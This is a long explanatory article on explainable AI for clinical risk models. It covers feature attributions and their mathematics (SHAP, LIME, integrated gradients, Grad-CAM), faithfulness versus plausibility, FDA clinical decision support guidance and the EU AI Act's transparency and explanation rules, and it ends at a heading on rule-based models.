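# Explainable AI in high-stakes health decisions: showing which data and causal rules drove a model's output

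## What is being explained, to whom, and why the law asks for it

Explainable AI is machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model gave the output it did. In health care, models estimate risks, analyze scans, suggest diagnoses and rank treatments, and staff use the results to decide who gets an intensive-care bed, a biopsy or a home visit. Many models combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow by looking at the arithmetic. An explanation is a shorter account of how the model reached its output, which a doctor, health official, engineer or patient can try to check.

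### A risk score and the decision that follows

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has spent six days in hospital with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. She is now well enough to go home. Before she leaves, a program takes from her electronic record her age, her blood pressure, a blood test of kidney function, her drugs and their doses, and the number of hospital stays in the past year. It outputs a single number, a 32% chance that she will be back in hospital within 30 days.

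A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, set how much each item counts. The developers gave the algorithm the records of, say, 50,000 earlier patients, including whether each one came back within 30 days, and it adjusted the model's internal numbers until the estimates closely fitted those outcomes. The developers then checked the model on patients whose records had not been used in the fitting. Any pattern that improves the estimate can end up in a model built this way, whether or not it would make medical sense to a cardiologist.

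If the number is above the hospital's threshold, perhaps 25%, a nurse visits the patient during her first week at home. Her doctor can still cancel the visit, keep her in hospital for another day or change her drugs. Things can go wrong at every step. The kidney result may belong to another patient, the developers may have built the model on records from a hospital with much younger patients, or the number may be right but the home visit may not help her.

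### What an explanation can be

The most common explanation of a score like this one is a feature attribution, which shows how much each input raised or lowered one output of the model. If the average patient in the hospital's records has a risk of 18%, the attribution for this woman might be plus 8 points for three earlier admissions, plus 5 for a high dose of diuretics (drugs that drain fluid), plus 3 for poor kidney function, and minus 2 for steady blood pressure. The points add up to the gap between 18% and her score of 32%. There are several competing mathematical methods for calculating them. A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output, for instance that with one earlier admission instead of three, she would have stayed under the 25% threshold.

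Both of these explain one output. An explanation of the whole model describes how it behaves across all patients, for example that kidney function affects the score more than any other input and that predicted risk rises steeply once kidney function falls below a certain level. The two kinds of explanation can differ and both be correct, because an input that matters little on average, such as a rarely prescribed drug, may be the main influence on one patient's score.

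An interpretable model is simple enough to read and follow without a separate explanation. One example is a points score that a nurse can add up on paper, with two points for poor kidney function and one for each earlier admission. Nobody can read a neural network with millions of internal numbers that way, so developers compute a post hoc explanation after training. One method is to fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the opaque model's outputs, and read that instead. A post hoc explanation is a separate calculation that describes the model's own, and the description can be wrong.

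That possibility is the reason for separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. The model might have given this woman a high score mostly because her file contained an admission form used only at the hospital's older site, where more patients had returned over the years. The form would be a shortcut, a signal that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. An explanation that listed kidney function and earlier admissions would satisfy most cardiologists but be false, while one that named the form would be faithful but look absurd. A doctor can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires testing the model.

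Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model may give no guidance on treatment. Patients on high doses of diuretics return to hospital more often, and the model may well use that fact. But a failing heart both leads doctors to prescribe high doses and sends patients back to hospital. This is confounding, in which a shared cause makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. A doctor who read "high dose, plus 5 points" as advice to cut the dose could harm the patient. To make that decision, the doctor would need to know the causal effect of the dose, which is the difference in outcome that would follow from changing the dose rather than just observing it. Causal effects can be stated as causal rules. These are if-then statements that say how acting on the condition changes the outcome, or for whom an intervention works. An example is "If a nurse visits this kind of patient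 within a week, fewer return." A model fitted to predict returns from past records does not supply such a rule, however well it predicts.

Claims about explainable health models therefore run together three questions that need separate answers:

- Does the explanation match the model?
- Does the model match the causes of disease?
- Does the explanation improve a decision?

The diuretic line matches the model but misstates the causes. Even a faithful explanation of a causally sound model may improve nothing if the doctor would have ordered the home visit anyway. An unfaithful explanation could even help, for example by prompting a hurried doctor to reopen the chart. The evidence also differs. Mathematics and tests on models help show whether an explanation matches the model, trials and causal analysis help show what causes disease, and only studies of people making decisions can show whether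 the decisions get better.

### Four readers with different needs

The clinician has one patient and a few minutes. She may know things that the model does not, so an explanation is useful to her if it shows where that knowledge applies. For example, if an explanation shows that three earlier admissions added 8 points to the patient's score, and she knows that two of them were for a broken wrist, she can judge whether the 8 points are warranted.

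A health official dividing forty nurses among districts has little use for a list of reasons behind one patient's score. He needs to know how the model ranks people overall, which groups it places high or low, and whether it predicts the problem he wants to relieve. He also needs causal knowledge, because sending nurses is an intervention, and the people at highest risk are not always those a visit would help most.

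Developers look for faults. A strange explanation is valuable to them because it can show, for example, that a score rests on an admission form, which they can then repair. They have time to run further tests, so they can accept a technical, ugly explanation if it is faithful. A smooth, plausible one could hide a defect.

A patient who wants to contest a decision needs its main grounds in plain words, a way to check whether the data about her were correct, and some idea of how the program, the threshold and the doctor each contributed to it. A counterfactual explanation can help with part of this. If it shows that a different number of past admissions would have changed the result, she can dispute the number on file. A chart of forty attributions would be much less useful to her.

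### The American test: can a clinician review the basis?

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends partly on explanation. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device or a pattern from a monitoring system. It must work with medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as treatment guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. And it must be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when making decisions about an individual patient. The FDA calls this fourth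 condition Criterion 4.

The FDA has revised its reading of the statute several times. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, two of its staff, Faruq and Deoras (2026), list drafts from 2017 and 2019 and final versions from September 2022 and January 6, 2026. The agency re-issued the latest version with a small correction on January 29, and that re-issue, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is now current. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the statute another way.

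For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended users and patient population. It should also identify the inputs, how to obtain them and the data quality required, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. That description should include the results of clinical validation and enough about the data for a clinician to judge whether they represent her own patients. The output should give relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected input values. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the algorithm is. The agency also advises against overloading users with information and recommends putting the points most relevant to the decision first.

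Much of this list concerns how the model was developed and validated. It does not name feature attributions, and one of the agency's examples of adequate disclosure does not use them. In that example, a program uses a lung patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up options. It describes the analysis in plain language, compares the patient's activity over time with that of similar people in the database, and flags days with missing step counts. The guidance comes closest to requiring reasons for a particular output in an example of inadequate disclosure, where a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent and the labelling states the purpose and intended users, but the program still fails Criterion 4 because the developers do not adequately disclose its inputs, omit details of the development and validation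 data, and give the clinician no way to understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

A program that does not qualify for the exemption can still be sold, but as a device subject to FDA oversight. Explanation is necessary for the exemption but not always sufficient. Programs that analyse scans fail the condition on medical images, so a saliency map (an attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels) does not change their status.

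Urgency also matters. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. This is one reason an alarm for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device, as is software that monitors hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration. Earlier guidance treated urgency as a bar under the condition on recommendations, but according to Faruq and Deoras, the agency now considers it under Criterion 4 instead. The change is consistent with the agency's reasoning, which rests on automation bias, the human tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. The FDA argues that this bias leads people to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because no prompt came, and that both errors are more likely when time is short.

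A program that gives one specific output instead of a list of options does not count as supporting a recommendation. But the agency intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a risk score for future cardiovascular events that uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood marker of strain on the heart. The agency would not enforce the rules for that score. If the same score predicted an event within the next 24 hours, it would fail Criterion 4 and the agency would regulate it. The score would also fail the conditions on inputs if genomic data of no established relevance were added.

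The heart-failure patient's discharge score may or may not count as a device. It uses routine items from her record and predicts 30 days ahead, which leaves time for review. However, a program that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure is a device, according to the FDA, because it supports time-critical decisions.

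### The European rules and their new dates

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its duties to "high-risk" systems and does not exempt a system because its output can be explained. A system can be high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services or triaging emergency patients. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already falls under the EU safety laws in Annex I and needs an outside body's assessment. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. The hospital would be the deployer of the discharge score.

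Article 13 sets out the provider's duties to the deployer. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13*, high-risk systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and must come with clear and complete instructions for use. The provision requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency but prescribes no method. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, treats explainability techniques as one contribution to compliance and as a direct source for some of the details that the instructions must contain. A provider might equally argue that a readable points score or thorough documentation meets the requirement.

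Under Article 14, the people the hospital assigns to oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. *Article 14* also requires them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The law firm DLA Piper also lists the ability to interpret outputs, disregard or override them, and interrupt the system.

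Article 86 lets a patient demand an explanation from a deployer that bases a decision on an Annex III system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Because these explanations concern the decision, a hospital could arguably give them without examining how the model works internally. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations that go further and let people effectively challenge the decision.

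The right in Article 86 also covers only Annex III systems, so a patient whose doctor acted on a score that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device appears to have no claim under it. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent right.

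Few of these duties bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026; its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems. The duties for Annex III systems now start on December 2, 2027, and those for products under Annex I on August 2, 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Articles 13 and 14 follow this timetable, so a hospital score that is high-risk as a medical device has until August 2028. The duties may also be reduced before then, since according to the preamble the Commission may limit particular requirements where a product's safety law already protects people equally well. This could extend to medical devices.

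The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classification and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the wording, the general date of August 2, 2026 applies to it. The Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium) gave the same date before the amendment, in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so whether a patient can use the right before then is an open question.

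### The assumption behind the rules

The American test and the European articles on transparency and oversight are based on the same premise, that a person who sees the reasons for a machine's advice will notice when the advice is wrong. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on several steps. Suppose the laboratory mixed up the heart-failure patient's blood sample and her kidneys are healthy. To expose the mistake, the explanation must truthfully report that the kidney result raised her score. Her doctor must read it, remember or look up last month's normal result, and treat the new result as a warning, though it could just as easily seem a sensible reason for the score. The doctor must then make a different decision. If any of these steps fails, the error goes uncorrected, and a tidy list of reasons may even have made the wrong score more persuasive.

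Lawmakers and regulators have recognised part of the difficulty. The FDA does not rely on independent review when time is short, and the AI Act calls for overseers to be aware of their own tendency to defer to a system's output, known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that awareness is enough. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they find that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty of awareness is hard to enforce. The only evidence of effective review that the FDA mentions under Criterion 4 is usability testing, which it says some developers may need to do. Researchers have run randomised experiments to test whether clinicians who see explanations catch more of a model's errors than clinicians who see only its output.

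## How attribution methods score the inputs, and what the mathematics proves

Readers need to know what a feature attribution's numbers measure to judge whether it correctly reports what raised the heart-failure patient's score. "Plus 3 points for poor kidney function" compares the model's output with what it would have been without any information about her kidneys. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software must substitute something, and the choice affects the attribution. Four widely used methods, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, handle this problem differently.

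### Shapley values: averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, the method treats the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings. It starts with the output before the model has any information about the patient, then reveals her inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Because an input's effect may depend on which inputs came before it, the method repeats this for every possible order and averages each input's effects.

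A model might estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital from low blood pressure and high lactate, an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The risk is 10% with neither sign known, 20% with high lactate alone, 30% with low blood pressure alone and 60% with both. If lactate is added first, it raises the risk by 10 points and blood pressure raises it by another 40. If blood pressure is added first, it raises the risk by 20 points and lactate raises it by another 30. Averaged over the two orders, lactate contributes 20 points and blood pressure 30, which add up to the total rise of 50.

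On its own, lactate adds only 10 points and blood pressure adds 20. The other 20 points appear only when the model has both signs, and the averaging gives half of them to each. A chart of the attributions doesn't show this, because it would look the same for a model in which lactate always added 20 points and blood pressure always added 30. Yet for high lactate alone, that model's output would be 30% instead of 20%.

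The general formula for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already revealed, $|S|$ is the number of inputs in it, and $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only those inputs. The difference on the right is the change in output when input $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of revealing the inputs in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. With two inputs, it is always one half. The number of groups doubles with each extra input and exceeds a trillion at forty inputs, so for most models the software has to estimate the result.

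### SHAP and its reference patients

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They define $v(S)$ as the average output over patients who share the known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

In this definition, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the patient being scored, and $X$ is a patient from the reference data, usually the training data. When none of the patient's inputs are known, $v$ is the average output over the reference patients, like the 18% in the heart-failure example. The attributions therefore depend on who the reference patients are. If they were all in their seventies, a 74-year-old's age would probably add little to her score. If they included every adult in the hospital, her age might add a lot, even though the model and her score would be the same.

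The dependence is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If the inputs are independent of one another, the SHAP value is the weight times the patient's distance from the average:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$$

Suppose the predicted risk falls by half a point for each extra unit of blood pressure, the average pressure is 120 and the patient's is 90. The attribution for her blood pressure is −0.5 × (90 − 120), or +15 points. It is positive even though a higher pressure would lower her risk score. A patient with a pressure of exactly 120 would get an attribution of zero from the same model.

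The primer *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains SHAP values to clinical researchers as points of risk. In its example, the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%. The difference comes from adding 2 points for age and 4 for blood pressure, then subtracting 1 for current medications. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues also fitted a model to 1,189 heart-disease records. For one patient, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted probability by 0.15, and the slope of one segment of the heart tracing raised it by 0.14. The final score alone would not have shown that these two strong influences almost cancelled out. They also warn that the "average" patient in the data may not represent typical clinical cases.

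### Filling in what is missing

Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP and the shortcuts for calculating it can give different scores. Suppose a diagnosis code appears in two identical columns of the patient record, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The code is 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest. The model outputs the value of $X_1$ and ignores $X_2$. For a patient with 1 in both columns, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP must divide a difference of 0.5 between the two columns.

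When only $X_2$ is known, the software has to fill in $X_1$. It can draw a value from all the reference patients regardless of their $X_2$, which gives an average output of 0.5. Or it can draw only from patients with the same $X_2$, for whom $X_1$ is always 1.

| | $X_1$ filled in independently of $X_2$ | $X_1$ filled in from $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only $X_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
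| Output with only $X_2$ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of $X_1$** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Attribution of $X_2$** | 0 | 0.25 |

When the software fills in $X_1$ independently of $X_2$, revealing $X_2$ never changes the output, so $X_2$ gets no credit. If it instead fills in $X_1$ from $X_2$, whichever column is revealed first gets the full 0.5, so each gets 0.25 on average, even though the model never uses $X_2$.

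Lundberg and Lee's definition fills in missing inputs from matching patients, but they allow independent filling as an approximation because it is easier to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the approximation is conceptually right and the definition is wrong. On its account, leaving out an input means intervening on what goes into the model, so the software should not use the remaining inputs to guess the missing one. The paper adds that some researchers have since "improved" SHAP by bringing it closer to the definition it rejects.

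Independent filling mixes one patient's values with another's, so it can run the model on people who could not exist, such as a pregnant man. The output for such a case may be arbitrary, because the developers had no similar patients to fit the model to. Filling in from matching patients avoids this but is harder. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that an exact calculation for $d$ inputs would require $2^d$ different probability distributions.

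The choice matters when someone audits a model for a sensitive input. If a model ignores ethnicity but uses a postcode that matches it perfectly, filling in from matching patients would give ethnicity half of the postcode's credit. That would mislead an auditor who wanted to know which columns the model uses, but it might be useful to one who wanted to know whether the scores carry information about ethnicity.

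In their survey of the mathematics, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two ways of filling in missing inputs agree only if the inputs are independent of one another, which is rare in medical records. Researchers have also proposed causal Shapley values, which fill in the missing inputs according to what an intervention on the known ones would do. Independent filling has the best claim to faithfulness in the narrow sense, because it gives no credit to an input that the model does not use.

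### What the axioms settle

SHAP's reputation owes much to a theorem about uniqueness. Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, and they list three desirable properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

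Only Shapley values have all three. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), game theorists call local accuracy "additivity" and consistency "monotonicity". Shapley values are also the only attributions that satisfy another common set of axioms: the attributions add up to the total, inputs with interchangeable effects get equal credit, an input that never changes $v$ gets none, and the attributions for the sum of two games equal the sum of the attributions for each game.

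The theorem gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen $v$. Both columns of the table above satisfy every axiom. The axioms give no credit to an input that never changes $v$, but an input the model doesn't use can still receive credit, because $v$ and the model are different functions. When the software fills in $X_1$ from $X_2$, revealing $X_2$ changes $v$ even if the model doesn't use $X_2$.

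A zero attribution also does not prove that an input has no effect. *Null importance* (2026) explains that an input with no effect gets zero, but so does an input whose positive and negative contributions cancel. If the risk with both signs in the lactate example were 20% instead of 60%, lactate would add 10 points when it comes first and subtract 10 when it comes second. Its attribution would be zero, although it would change the output in both orders.

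Attribution methods can also credit an input that has no statistical association with the outcome. Such an input is called a suppressor variable if it helps the model to use another input, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises proofs that Shapley values, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all credit suppressor variables. Suppose a laboratory machine drifts from day to day and distorts the measurement of a blood marker for heart failure. A model that also receives the size of the drift can subtract it and recover the true level of the marker. The drift then gets a non-zero attribution, which is faithful because the model uses it, but a doctor would be wrong to take the drift for a risk factor.

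### LIME: a straight line near one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which fits a surrogate model around a single case. A curved surface can look almost flat from close up, and LIME relies on the opaque model being nearly flat around the patient. It works in four steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that can be on or off, such as the words in a clinical note or patches of similar pixels in a scan.
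2. Switch off random components many times, and record the model's output each time.
3. Give each altered case a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with a small number of components to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

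Here $z$ is an altered case, $z'$ is its list of on and off components, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ short. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks with the distance $D$ from the original case, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. The formula contains no reference population, but someone has to decide what "off" means, how to measure distance and how wide to make the neighbourhood. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues turn a patch off by replacing it with plain grey.

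These settings change the attributions. For example, we can apply LIME to the original lactate model, treating unknown signs as off and halving a case's weight for each sign that is off. The best-fitting line then gives about 23 points to lactate and 33 to blood pressure, and estimates the patient's risk at 58% instead of the model's 60%. If all four cases have equal weight, the attributions return to 20 and 30, but the line's estimate drops to 55%.

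Lundberg and Lee proved that a particular choice of weights makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values. These weights force the linear model to match the original model exactly when all inputs are on and when all are off. Their Kernel SHAP method uses these weights to estimate Shapley values by regression.

If the model is highly nonlinear even for cases similar to the patient's, the best linear approximation may still be unfaithful, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest measuring how well the approximation fits the altered cases and showing the result to the user. SHAP values add up to the model's output however strongly the inputs interact, so their total doesn't reveal this kind of problem.

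### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes from a baseline

The gradient of a neural network's output is its slope with respect to each input, or how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly. Software can calculate it directly, but the slope alone can be a poor attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though that input produced the whole rise.

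Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the patient's values. The software approximates the integral by calculating the slopes at a series of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 are usually enough. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ and using more points if the attributions do not.

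The baseline is a single input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The formula multiplies each slope by $x_i-x'_i$, so with a black baseline, a completely black pixel gets a score of zero regardless of how the network uses it. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a collapsed lung can appear as a dark area without the usual lung markings. A neutral baseline is even harder to find for blood results, because a potassium level of zero would be fatal.

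Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In the image they show, the attributions clustered on the lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundaries of lesions. The pattern is plausible, but that doesn't establish that it reflects how the network computed the grade.

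Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the whole difference between a model's output and its baseline output among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and a case with values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values give half to each, because neither input raises the output until the other has also risen. Sundararajan and colleagues say that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

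### Grad-CAM: a coarse map of an image

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed a method for convolutional neural networks, a common type of network for analysing images. Such a network passes the image through layers of filters that respond to patterns. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where its pattern occurs. Filters in the early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, while those in the last convolutional layer respond to larger structures and still preserve their rough location. Grad-CAM uses the maps from that last layer:

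$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Here $y^c$ is the network's score for class $c$, such as pneumonia, $A_{ij}^k$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the map. The first formula gives each feature map a weight equal to the average slope of the pneumonia score with respect to the map's cells. The second adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero.

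Grad-CAM needs no baseline image or reference data. But its values are not points of risk and do not add up to the network's score, and the step that removes negative totals also removes evidence against the diagnosis. The map is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the last layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. The map looks smooth because the grid has been enlarged to fit the image. A bright patch over the lower left lung does not show whether the network responded to a shadow, a rib or a wire there.

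### The impossibility theorems

Doctors and developers usually want to know what the model would do if its input were different, and rarely want a division of credit for its own sake. For instance, they may want to know whether a lower lactate would reduce the score, or whether removing a hospital's mark from an X-ray would change it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot be relied on to answer such questions.

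The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a patient and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, but that does not show that they are reliable.

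The proof rests on two assumptions. First, the input can vary within a range around the patient's value, and some of the baseline data lie outside that range. A single reference patient with a clearly different blood pressure can be enough. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the patient while following a simple function made up of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this condition.

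Two models take blood pressure as their only input. Both give a patient with a blood pressure of 90 a risk of 30%, and both have an average output of 20% over the reference patients. Because SHAP is complete, it gives blood pressure plus 10 points in both models. But near 90, the risk rises with blood pressure in one model and falls in the other, so the 10 points don't show which way the risk would move. The averages can still be equal because the models' outputs for patients far from 90 can offset the difference. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs, because if the output depends only on blood pressure, then blood pressure must receive all 10 points.

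Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the patient and any attribution value, there is a model with both. It follows that any rule for inferring the behaviour from the attribution is subject to the limit

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the probability that it rules out a behaviour that is absent, each for the worst case among the models considered. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, while always answering yes scores 1 on sensitivity and 0 on specificity. The two scores sum to 1 in both cases, and no rule based on the attributions can achieve a higher sum.

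The theorem applies to three things users commonly try to infer from an attribution: whether a small change in an input would affect the output, whether raising or lowering the input would improve the output, and whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A positive attribution does not mean that raising the input would raise the output, and the output may still be sensitive to an input whose attribution is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and others, who took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival comparison. The theorem shows that this conclusion is not guaranteed to be better than a guess.

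This is a worst-case result, so attributions may be more reliable for a hospital's own model, fitted to real data, than for the models in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. They prove that for a simple family of curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time, given a condition on the baseline. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, none of them clinical, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

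The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues rules out a general guarantee that SHAP values reveal how the model would respond to a change. SHAP still satisfies completeness and linearity, and its values correctly divide the gap between the patient's score and the average. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

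### Direct queries and simpler models

To answer such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with different inputs. For example, a developer can change the heart-failure patient's earlier admissions from three to one and check whether the score stays under the threshold. For a similar purpose, Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend individual conditional expectation plots, which show how a patient's predicted risk changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed.

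Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that running a model enough times will detect whether it responds to an input, provided there is a limit to how steeply its output can change. In their example, a developer wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such a response more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The same test needs only five runs for a single input, but the number grows exponentially as inputs are added because the developer has to try them in combination. Ten inputs are still manageable, since Ribeiro and colleagues ran a model of 1,000 decision trees 5,000 times for a single LIME explanation, which took less than three seconds on a laptop.

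Direct queries also have limits. The developer must know what to ask, and changing one input while holding the rest fixed can describe a patient who could not exist. The answer also describes only the model, so it doesn't show how to treat a patient, as with the diuretic dose.

The theorem also need not apply to a simpler type of model. In the linear example above, blood pressure received plus 15 points for a patient 30 units below average. Dividing 15 by −30 gives the weight of −0.5, which shows how any change in blood pressure would affect the score. This fails only if the patient's blood pressure is exactly average, and anyone who has the weights does not need the attribution.

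*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs cannot represent some very simple functions that have only one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. In the lactate example, a group score could assign the 20 shared points to the two signs together rather than splitting them.

Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, used SHAP to help design a simpler model for predicting falls and related injuries among 245,614 patients over 50 in south-east Scotland. They first fitted an opaque model made up of many decision trees, then searched its SHAP values for inputs they could drop, nonlinear effects, and pairs of inputs that interacted. They used what they found to build a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event.

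On patients not used for fitting, the Cox model's C-index rose from 0.805 to 0.815, compared with 0.820 for the opaque model. The C-index is roughly the probability that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will fall first. This use of SHAP does not depend on every attribution being faithful, because the researchers tested the resulting changes on new data. But the final model has 36 inputs and 221 interaction terms, so few people could work through a patient's score by hand, even though anyone can look up the weights.

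## Models written as rules, and rules extracted from opaque models

Decision trees, rule lists, points scores and additive models can be short enough for a clinician to work through in her head, whereas few people could work through 221 interaction terms at a bedside. Nobody has to test whether the explanation of such a short model is faithful, because the clinician reads the calculation itself. Developers also extract short rules from models they cannot read, but then they need to test whether the rules are faithful to the model.

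### Trees and rule lists

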